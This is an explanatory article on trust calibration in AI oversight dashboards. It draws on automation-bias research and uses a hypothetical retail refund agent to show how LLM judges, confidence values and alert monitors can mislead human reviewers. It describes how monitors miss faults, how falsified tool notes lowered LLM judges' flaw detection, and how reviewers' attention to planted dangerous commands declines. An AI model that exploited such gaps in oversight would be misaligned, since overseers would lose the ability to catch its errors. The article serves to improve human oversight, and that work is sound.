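# Trust calibration and interface design in AI oversight dashboards

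## What an oversight dashboard shows, and what well-placed trust in it means

An AI oversight dashboard is a screen that people use to supervise language models (programs that generate text) and agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling other software). These systems can produce thousands of answers a day, more than anyone will read, so the dashboard mostly shows automated assessments of them. A *quality signal* is any automated output that indicates how good or safe a model's work is, such as a score, a confidence value, an alert or a passed check. The *reviewer* is the person who reads the dashboard and can accept, reject, stop or escalate the work. Researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms decades ago called the person in this role an operator, and much of what is known about the job comes from their research.

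*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, defines oversight as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening to reduce its risks sufficiently. According to the report, oversight works only when overseers can find out what matters, have the power to change it, and have the self-control and intentions the role requires. The first two conditions depend on the dashboard.

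### A dashboard for a customer-service agent

A hypothetical online retailer, based on common features, has an agent that answers questions about deliveries and returns and can issue refunds. The agent handles about 1,000 conversations a day.

| On the screen | What it is | Who reads it | What hangs on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge score: 4.4 out of 5 | An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, marks each finished conversation for correctness, tone and policy | Head of customer service | Whether the agent takes on more kinds of request or goes back to its previous version |
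| Confidence: 0.93 | The agent's own figure for how likely an answer is to be right | Reviewer on shift | Whether the answer stands unread |
| Alert queue: 67 today | A monitor, an automated classifier, flags conversations that look like breaches of policy | Reviewer on shift | Which conversations to open, and whether to stop the agent |
| Trace | The record of the agent's plan, steps, tool calls and sources in one conversation | Whoever investigates an alert | Whether the alert is right, and whether to escalate |
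| Approval button | An approval prompt: the agent asks permission before any refund above £200 | Team leader | Whether the money leaves |

The score, the confidence value and the alert are verdicts, which a reviewer can accept without looking any further. The reviewer can use the trace to check them, but reading it takes minutes. Pressing the approval button releases money, and a team leader with forty requests waiting may press it after only a glance at a value of 0.93.

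Nobody in this arrangement sees everything. Suppose that 20 of the day's 1,000 conversations are disasters, the judge grades each of them 1, and the other 980 average 4.47. The head of customer service then sees an average of 4.40, and the drop of 0.07 looks like normal daily variation.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Most researchers start from the definitions in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which on a dashboard means acting on the signal instead of checking independently. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, which shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Time, effort, workload and confidence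 in one's own ability also affect this process. A reviewer who doubts the agent's confidence values may therefore approve its answers without checking because the working day is nearly over, while another who trusts the monitor may still read every conversation because the company requires it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka observed people doing something close to the first of these. Her paper *Automation* reports an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this half that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. Afterwards they estimated that the aid's directives were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. By that measure, they trusted it too little. Yet on the six occasions when the gauges contradicted the aid's instructions, they followed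 the aid 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter of them followed it all six times. The students were also steering with a joystick throughout, which left little attention for cross-checking. That is a fair objection to applying the results to pilots, but a reviewer with a full queue is in much the same position as the students.

More recent work finds that people's trust in AI is linked, but only loosely, to their reliance on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed an AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) cited hallucinations and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI systems but still relied on them heavily, partly because asking an AI avoids the social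 barriers to asking a human expert.

People often read surveys of programmers the same way, with less justification. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) found that use was rising while trust fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and 33% trusted it. But using a tool is different from relying on it case by case, since a developer can use one all day and still distrust its output and check every line.

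Asking reviewers whether they trust a dashboard will not show whether they use it well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach this conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* from a review of 22 experiments, and they warn that behavioural measures can also mislead. If a system is usually right, a person who accepts everything will score well on agreement and accuracy without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The test is what the person does when the signal is wrong. *Overreliance* is accepting a signal when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right.

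### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe well-placed trust by three properties, and a reviewer's trust can have one without the others.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Judging by their estimates, Skitka's students distrusted the system.

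*Resolution* is how much trust changes when reliability changes. Suppose the retailer's monitor is right 95 times in 100, the confidence value 75 times and the judge score 55 times, but a reviewer expects 78, 75 and 72. Her trust is correct on average, since both sets of figures average 75. It is still nearly useless for deciding which source to rely on, because she trusts the monitor only a little more than the judge score, which is right only slightly more than half the time. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust.

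*Specificity* concerns what the trust attaches to, and it can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some functions more than others. The head of customer service might trust the judge's marks on tone but not on refund amounts. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes as the system's trustworthiness changes over time. If the retailer shortens its returns window on Monday and nobody updates the judge's instructions, the judge's marks on returns deserve less trust from Monday, however accurate they were over the past year.

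Functional specificity matters more with language models than it did with autopilots. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that leading models do well at some hard tasks and fail at others that look simpler. An operator who sees a pump handle a heavy load can reasonably expect it to handle a light one, but the same inference is unsafe with a language model. An agent that correctly works out a three-way exchange across two currencies may still misread a delivery date, and a single level of trust in "the agent" cannot reflect both facts.

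### Misuse, disuse and the two errors of automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation *misuse*, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. The team leader who approves refunds because the confidence value is 0.93 is misusing that value. They call neglect or underuse of automation *disuse*, and trace it most often to false alarms. The reviewer who has stopped opening the alert queue after a week of false alerts is an example. They use a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to what is left for the people doing it, and they point out that this can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation.

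*Automation bias* is a form of misuse in which people favour an automated output over contrary evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts the usual definition, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error.

A commission error is following a wrong signal. For example, the monitor flags a refund as fraudulent, and the reviewer blocks it even though the trace shows the courier's scan of the returned parcel. An omission error is missing a problem that the monitor did not flag. The agent promises a customer a five-year warranty that the retailer does not offer, the monitor has no rule about warranties, and nobody opens the conversation.

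Lyell and colleagues measured both in an experiment with on-screen alerts, a setup similar to the alert queue. They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in nine invented cases, each containing one serious prescribing error. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Students missed the error in 49.1% of cases without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed the error in 77.8% of cases and dropped the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The 77.8% figure is hard to interpret because the missing alert always came with a false one, so some students may have stopped looking once they thought they had found the problem.

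Skitka's study can separate the two because the same six events occurred for students with and without the aid. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the six events, while those whose aid failed to mention the events missed 2.44. Even so, the group with the aid did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. Removing the aid would have prevented most of the omission errors but made overall performance worse, a tradeoff that dashboard designers ordinarily face.

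### Four quantities from 1,000 conversations

Whether someone relies too much on alerts depends on how often the alerts are right, which can be counted. Suppose a reviewer has checked all 1,000 of the retailer's conversations and established which were actually bad.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- The *base rate* is the share of all items that are bad: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
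- The *hit rate* is the share of bad items that the monitor flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- *Alert precision* is the share of alerts that point to a real problem: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Hit rate and alert precision are easy to confuse. A manager who hears that the monitor "catches 90%" tends to assume that an alert is 90% likely to be right, but the reviewer who opens the queue finds that nearly three in four alerts are false. Both figures describe the same monitor on the same day. They differ because good conversations are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the bad ones. If 20% of 1,000 conversations were bad, the same monitor would raise 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones, and precision would be 82%. False alerts caused by a low base rate are the mechanism behind the disuse that Parasuraman and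 Riley describe. In their account, designers often trade false alarms against misses without considering how rare the condition is.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The monitor classifies 949 of 1,000 conversations correctly, fewer than the 980 that a monitor would classify correctly if it never raised an alert.

The table also shows that no single level of trust in the monitor can be correct. A flagged conversation has about a 27% chance of being bad, which is enough to justify opening it but far too low to justify blocking a customer. Only 2 of the 933 unflagged conversations are bad, so a reviewer can be 99.8% confident that any one of them is fine. Whether the reviewer should rely on the absence of an alert depends on how much harm the two missed conversations cause.

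*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a signal and the signal's actual reliability. It differs from *confidence calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an agent assigns 0.9 confidence to a hundred answers and ninety are correct, its confidence is well calibrated, and an engineer can establish this without a reviewer. A reviewer who reads 0.9 as "certain" still has badly calibrated trust. Conversely, an agent may assign 0.95 confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time, and an experienced reviewer who has learned to subtract 25 points has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. Correcting the model's confidence scores would then mislead her, at least until she noticed the change.

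### Why these signals are harder to judge than a gauge

The students in Skitka's experiment could spot a bad instruction with one look at gauges they knew to be right. Reviewers of language models seldom have such a quick and reliable check.

The signals are often fluent prose, and a language model's wrong explanation reads much like a right one, whereas a faulty gauge may stick or jump. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that argued either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. When participants never learned the correct answers, they came to agree with the consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38% of the time, which the researchers treat as no difference in persuasiveness. Conversation also swayed people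 considerably more than a bare statement of the answer did. The questions were chosen to be hard enough that most people would be unsure, so a reviewer who knows the returns policy by heart should do better, though she may not on an unfamiliar case.

Unlike pressure, helpfulness and appropriate tone have no true value that a second instrument could check, and two competent supervisors may grade the same conversation 3 and 5. Some of the judge's criteria are factual, such as whether the refund amount was right, and others are matters of taste, but the dashboard combines them into a single score of 4.4. Someone has to decide whose opinion that score should match before anyone can say how reliable it is.

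Finally, an LLM judge may share the faults of the agent it grades, whereas a thermometer's faults are unrelated to the boiler's. The judge has learned from much the same sort of text as the agent, and may even be the same model with different instructions. Its approval adds little assurance where both tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if the agent wrongly gives a customer 60 days to return a coat because that is a common policy elsewhere, the judge may pass the answer for the same reason.

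The judge can also show automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave eleven configurations of language models the task of finding security flaws in computer code, along with notes from an analysis program, some of which they had falsified. A false note that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Security code differs from customer service, and the study did not have models grade their own output. But the retailer's traces contain many similar assurances, such as the order system's line "eligible for refund". If the judge accepts that line without checking it, the team leader at the approval button sees a high score and a reassuring trace that both depend on the same unchecked line.

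## How people come to trust or distrust an automated signal

The team leader who operates the retailer's approval button has no second instrument to consult, but she already trusts the agent, the judge and the monitor to some degree. Lee and See divide the information behind such trust into performance, process and purpose.

### What a reviewer can observe

*Performance* is what the automation does and has done, especially how reliably it achieves the operator's goals. *Process* is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. The three correspond roughly to ability, integrity and goodwill, the reasons people give for trusting each other.

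Performance seems to affect trust most. *Trust in automation. Part II*, which reports two experiments with a simulated process-control task, found that operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. But a dashboard shows people a signal's false alarms more readily than its misses. The reviewer who opens all 67 of the retailer's alerts learns that 49 were false, but she won't learn about the two bad conversations the monitor missed unless a customer complains. She mostly sees the monitor's false alarms, which wear down her trust.

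The confidence value creates the opposite problem, because she leaves answers marked 0.93 unread and never finds out which of them were wrong. A month without bad news then looks like good performance. The head of customer service knows even less about the judge, because the screen shows nothing to compare with its score of 4.4. To check it, someone would have to score a sample of conversations by hand and publish how often the judge agreed.

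Reviewers can read the judge's instructions, and the monitor's rules if it has written ones, but they cannot see how a language model gets from those instructions to a mark of 4. The judge may print a reason beside the mark, but that reason is another output and may not describe what produced the mark. Still, a reviewer who finds last year's returns window in the instructions has learned something important that she could not have learned from any score.

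Purpose is the easiest of the three to display. According to Lee and See, whether people consider it often depends on their having been told what the designer intended. Suppose the retailer's engineers built the judge to compare two versions of the agent, where a fault in the judge that affects both scores equally does little harm. The head of customer service sees only "4.4 out of 5" and uses it to decide whether the agent can take on warranty claims. Designers could add a line beside the score to warn her that nobody has tested the judge on warranty claims.

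People also infer one kind of information from another, taking good results as a sign of a sound method and a sensible-sounding method as a sign of good results. The second inference is risky with language models, which can produce a sensible-sounding account of almost anything. Lee and See add that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile. A reviewer who knows only that the monitor has been right so far cannot tell whether its first bad mistake is an isolated error or the start of a pattern.

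Reputation and office gossip give reviewers a starting level of trust before they have observed anything themselves. This starting level matters most while the situation is ambiguous and less as they gain experience. Occupation matters too. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

### How people lose trust after an error, and regain it

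In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to tie their earnings to the forecasts of either a statistical algorithm or a human. The algorithm was the better forecaster, but participants who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than participants who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

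In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people can rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but those told it came from an algorithm moved about 45% of the way towards it, while those told it came from other people moved about 30%.

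The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants knew nothing of the algorithm's record, whereas Dietvorst's turned against theirs after watching it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was people's own judgement, and that national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Reviewing later work in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) add that task difficulty and people's knowledge of AI also affect whether aversion or overreliance predominates.

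A new quality signal will probably start with more trust than its accuracy justifies and lose much of it after the first obvious error. But people react only to the errors they notice. They will notice if the monitor flags a thank-you note as abuse, and tell their colleagues, but they may never find out that the judge gave 5 out of 5 to a polite answer that misstates the returns policy. A dashboard signal with a few ridiculous errors can therefore lose more trust than one with many plausible errors.

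People's accounts of their own experience with language models are more mixed than the forecasting experiments suggest. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, that ran from December 2024 to January 2025. It asked mostly open questions about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model, using ChatGPT as the example. Trust had not changed for 49% of participants, had fallen slightly for 20% and a great deal for 31%. Some said their trust depended on the stakes. One trusted the information "100%" if it was allowed to be wrong, and 70–80% if it had to be correct.

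Ryser and colleagues describe this as calibration, but their survey cannot establish that because it did not measure how reliable ChatGPT was for any participant's questions. Keeping one's trust after a hallucination is sensible if that trust was already modest, and a mistake if it was not. Self-reports are also weak evidence of behaviour. Some participants said both that they always verified what the model told them and that they accepted its summaries without checking. A few seem to have lost trust only during the survey, when they read its example of a hallucination. One of them had used the model to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop, although the example showed only what such systems can do and gave no new information about those summaries.

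Having some control seems to help people return to an algorithm they know is imperfect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 experiments, participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. This control can be useful because algorithms often forecast better than people do. But dashboard designers should treat the result with some caution, because letting a reviewer change the judge's score from 4 to 3 may make her more willing to rely on the judge, which is an improvement only if she was relying on it too little.

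### Why attention falls when a signal is usually right

Aversion needs errors that people see. If a signal is steady and its errors are rare, people may stop looking for them.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that participants missed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. In a simulated cockpit, 24 people with no pilot training steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Sometimes the system failed to react, and the participant had to notice and step in. For one group, the system's reliability stayed constant, at 87.5% for some participants and about 56% for others. For the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33%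 of the system's failures, and those with varying reliability caught about 82%.

The difference seems to come from how steady the system's reliability was, since people who had seen it get worse kept an eye on it. Average reliability was much the same in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the engine to watch, participants caught nearly every failure in both conditions. So they had missed failures because their attention was divided. They had other things to do and had decided, or gradually come to assume, that the system was monitoring the gauges adequately.

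People miss more targets when targets are rare, even with no automation involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, a task meant to resemble checking luggage by X-ray. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, people gave up each search sooner.

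Some of those misses were accidental key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler task when people could correct their previous answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching simulated luggage still missed many rare targets even when they could make corrections. An undo button on a dashboard would therefore help with hasty clicks but not with searches that ended too early.

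The 30% comes from searching pictures for a tool, so it should not be applied to searching conversations for a false promise. But only 2 of the retailer's 933 unflagged conversations are bad, or about 0.2%, which is a fifth of the lowest rate that Wolfe and colleagues tested. A reviewer who reads 100 of them a day will come across a bad one roughly once a week. A better monitor would make her job harder, because it would leave fewer bad conversations for her to find.

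### Effort, attitude and knowledge

Both of those experiments used tasks that predate language models. Beck and colleagues studied people checking what they believed was an AI system's work, and the *International AI Safety Report* cites their experiment in its discussion of human oversight. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The researchers had written the statements themselves, which let them choose where the errors fell.

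The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to correct any figure they rejected, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three statements were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven statements, four of which were wrong.

Having to supply the right figure made people reject fewer statements. They let more wrong ones through, as the researchers had expected, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for other factors. The paper's abstract mentions the errors that people let through but not that accuracy held up. The experiment shows that extra work makes people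 object less, whether or not they have good reason to. A compulsory comment box beside the "reject" button on the retailer's dashboard could well have the same effect. Whether that does harm depends on whether it is worse to let a wrong refund through or to block a good one.

Neither the three early errors nor the bonus made a measurable difference. The result for the errors seems at odds with the findings on algorithm aversion, but nobody told participants which statements had been wrong, so those who missed the errors had nothing to react to. The table in front of them also showed the correct figure each time, so they could check every statement without forming a view of the system. The researchers themselves suggest that participants either had strong prior beliefs or were checking conscientiously.

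A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants filled in a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong statements and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Because the researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, this does not show that liking AI causes people to miss errors. Sceptical people may differ in other ways, such as how comfortable they are with tables of figures.

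Lee and See describe an older experiment that suggests the opposite. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. The two questionnaires asked about different things, and the tasks had little in common. Still, a manager would be unwise to choose reviewers by asking how they feel about AI.

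Participants' accuracy varied most with the knowledge needed to judge a statement, which had little to do with trust. They corrected 82% of the statements with misspelt or invented figures, and about 77% of those that took a real figure from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the accounting rules, they corrected 31%. One statement was correct only under a distinction that few of them knew, and 21% gave the right answer. By comparison, the groups with and without extra work differed by only two points. A person who does not know the returns policy will miss a breach of it even when reading carefully.

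### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

These experiments lasted an hour or two at most. Researchers have studied programmers to see how months of experience change a reviewer, because programmers' reviews of agents' work often leave a public record. A programmer or an agent proposes a change to shared software by submitting a *pull request*, which somebody reviews before the change is added. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment.

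Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests from coding agents, made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests. They split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

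The researchers also pooled all the reviews and sorted them into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time. From the least to the most experienced group, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments (notes on particular lines of code) fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comparing the early and late halves of each person's reviews is a safer way to measure the rise in approvals, because pooling gives the most weight to the people who reviewed most. Even the most experienced group was not simply approving everything, since about half of its reviews were comments with no verdict.

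Reviewers are unlikely to have become more lenient with everybody, because their approval rate rose for agents' code but fell for people's. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents'. These are monthly rates for the whole group, so they don't show what changed in any individual reviewer. Only 26 reviewers of agents' code had enough reviews in both periods for a comparison within the same person.

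Yu and colleagues lean towards *habituation*, in which people inspect less because they have grown used to approving. They reason that reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely, whereas the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because comments on code are usually questions or objections, and better code gives a careful reader less to object to. More approvals and fewer comments could therefore be expected if the code had improved, as well as if reviewers had become habituated.

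The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this does not settle the question either. Most of that time is presumably waiting, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

The study acknowledges that it did not directly measure code quality, and all four of the agents it analysed separately received updates in 2025. It notes that the typical pull request did not get smaller, but size is weak evidence of how many faults a pull request contains. The study also reports that approval tracked a reviewer's accumulated experience better than it tracked the date. However, each reviewer's experience grows over time, and the two effects are hard to separate with a median of only 17 reviews per person. The people instructing the agents may also have got better at it.

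### More automatic approval, more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar change among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user's permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

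The same people interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, whereas habituation alone would predict fewer interruptions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

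Interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance, however. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from people who already had enough help to continue alone. Part of the rise in interruptions is also mechanical, because people who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and must interrupt it instead.

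Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the move to automatic approval may just be people changing a default they never liked. Selection may matter too, because the figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was a very heavy user. People who distrusted the agent had probably used it less or given it up.

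Figures from Anthropic's own staff bear on whether Claude Code deserved the extra freedom. Its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. We would expect this if people were correctly learning that the agent needed less help. But Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, so the evidence that people were right to trust the agent is another quality signal from the same family of models.

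### Telling justified learning from habituation

Checking less can be right when an agent improves. Suppose that checking a refund costs the retailer £2 of the team leader's time and catches 80% of wrongful refunds, which lose £250 each. If one refund in 20 is wrongful, a check saves £10 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × £250), well above its cost. If the agent improves until only one in 200 is wrongful, a check saves only £1 on average and still costs £2. A team leader who then stops checking ordinary refunds has correctly learned that they are no longer worth checking, even though she will approve a few bad ones she would once have caught. She should still check a refund of £2,500, because that check saves £10 on average.

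In the cockpit experiment, too, complacency means checking the gauges less often than the automation's reliability and the stakes justify. Missing a failure does not prove complacency, since a person with three tasks has to look away from the gauges some of the time.

*Justified learning* is based on evidence, so it should reduce checking where the agent has improved and the stakes are low. Habituation comes from repetition and would reduce checking whether or not the agent had improved. Nobody can tell the two apart from the approval rate, as this invented example of 100 refund requests shows. For simplicity, the example assumes that the team leader never rejects a good request.

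| | First month | Sixth month, if the agent has improved | Sixth month, if the team leader reads less carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of them she catches | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Requests she approves | 84 | 92 | 92 |
| Bad requests she approves | 4 | 2 | 12 |

Her approval rate rises from 84% to 92% in both cases, but in one she approves half as many bad requests as before, and in the other three times as many. Of the four rows in this table, Yu and colleagues had only the third for their 400 reviewers.

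To fill in those rows, the retailer would need someone to recheck a random sample of requests from both months, including approved ones, without knowing what the team leader had decided. This gives the number of bad requests and the share she caught. The retailer could measure the second row more directly by planting known errors of equal difficulty in her ordinary work early and late, because the agent's improvement could not affect them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar test, in which paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is good evidence that attention can fall within a single session for reasons unrelated to the agent's quality, but weaker evidence about people who review their own projects over several months.

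Records of what reviewers open would also help. If the team leader still reads the trace for large refunds and unfamiliar products but skips it for £210 coats, she is adjusting her checks to the stakes. If she has stopped opening traces altogether, habituation is the more likely explanation. Counting complaints and reversed refunds would help too, although they arrive late and miss customers who were wrongly paid and kept quiet.

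On present evidence, both processes probably occur, but nobody knows in what proportion. They can also overlap in one person, who may start checking less for good reasons and keep doing so after the agent has changed. An update to the agent can immediately make six months of accurate learning out of date. The retailer would therefore need a new sample after every update, and a sample from the first month for comparison.

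## Find out how far the quality signal can be believed

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly to release excess pressure, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators believed the valve had closed because they relied on a control room light. But the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators did not heed other signs of the fault because they trusted the light.

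The light had been installed as a precaution a year earlier, after the same valve stuck open. *Three Mile Island incident summary 28 Mar 79*, from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes. Other factors contributed to the damage. The Commission also criticised the operators' training, and concluded that the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve if the operators had not cut back the emergency water supply.

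The signal to close was a *proxy*, something a display shows in place of the thing that matters. When the valve works, its position matches the signal, so nobody has reason to doubt the light. The two differ only when the valve fails, which is when the operators most need to know its position. Every signal on the retailer's dashboard is also a proxy.

| On the screen | What it records | What it leaves open |
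|---|---|---|
| "Refund issued" in the trace | The agent sent a refund request | Whether the customer received the money |
| Average judge score: 4.4 | Another language model's marks for the written conversations | Whether the answers were true |
| Confidence: 0.93 | A number that the agent produced with its answer | How often answers with that number are right |
| No alert | The monitor found nothing above its threshold | Whether there is a fault it was not built to find |
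| Passed check: "order number present" | The answer contains a number in the right format | Whether it is this customer's order |

An engineer can fix the first row by connecting the display to the payment provider's record of completed refunds, which is like fitting a sensor to the valve. There is no such record for the judge's marks, so the retailer has to find out how often they are right by comparing them with people's marks. The same comparison works for the monitor, although rare failures make it harder.

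### Compare the judge with people who know the policy

1. Write the criteria as questions with a yes or no answer, one for each quality that matters. "Is the refund amount right?" is easier to check than a mark out of 5 for correctness.
2. Draw a random sample of recent conversations, perhaps 200.
3. Have two people who know the returns policy label every conversation separately, without seeing the judge's marks or each other's.
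4. Measure how often the two people agree, and settle the cases where they differ.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the settled labels, for each quality and each type of case.
6. Repeat the exercise whenever anyone changes the agent, the judge, the instructions for either, or the policy itself.

The labellers must work blind because a mark on the screen would influence them just as it influences a reviewer. The sample must be random because the conversations people remember are mostly the odd ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), a labeller got through 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day. At that rate, two people who each labelled the same 200 conversations would need about three to four working weeks. The retailer's written chats should go faster because there are no speech-recognition errors to trace.

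Step 4 comes before step 5 because the judge can't match people more closely than the criteria allow. Suppose the two labellers each pass 180 of the 200 conversations. They both pass 170 and both fail 10, so they agree on 180, or 90%. Two people who each passed 90% of conversations at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, is the labellers' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The problem is easier to see in the failures, where both labellers failed only 10 of the 30 conversations that at least one of them failed.

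A judge that copied one of these labellers perfectly would still agree with the other only 90% of the time. If the head of customer service demands 95%, she is asking for more precision than the criteria allow. The labellers should discuss the 20 disputed conversations, with a third person deciding any they can't settle, and rewrite any question they interpreted differently. The original labels are also worth keeping as a record of which criteria people find hard.

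Labellers also change their minds about what they are looking for. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They studied nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria and automated checks and asks its user to grade some of a model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise the criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs the practitioners had seen, so the practitioners could not have written those criteria in advance.

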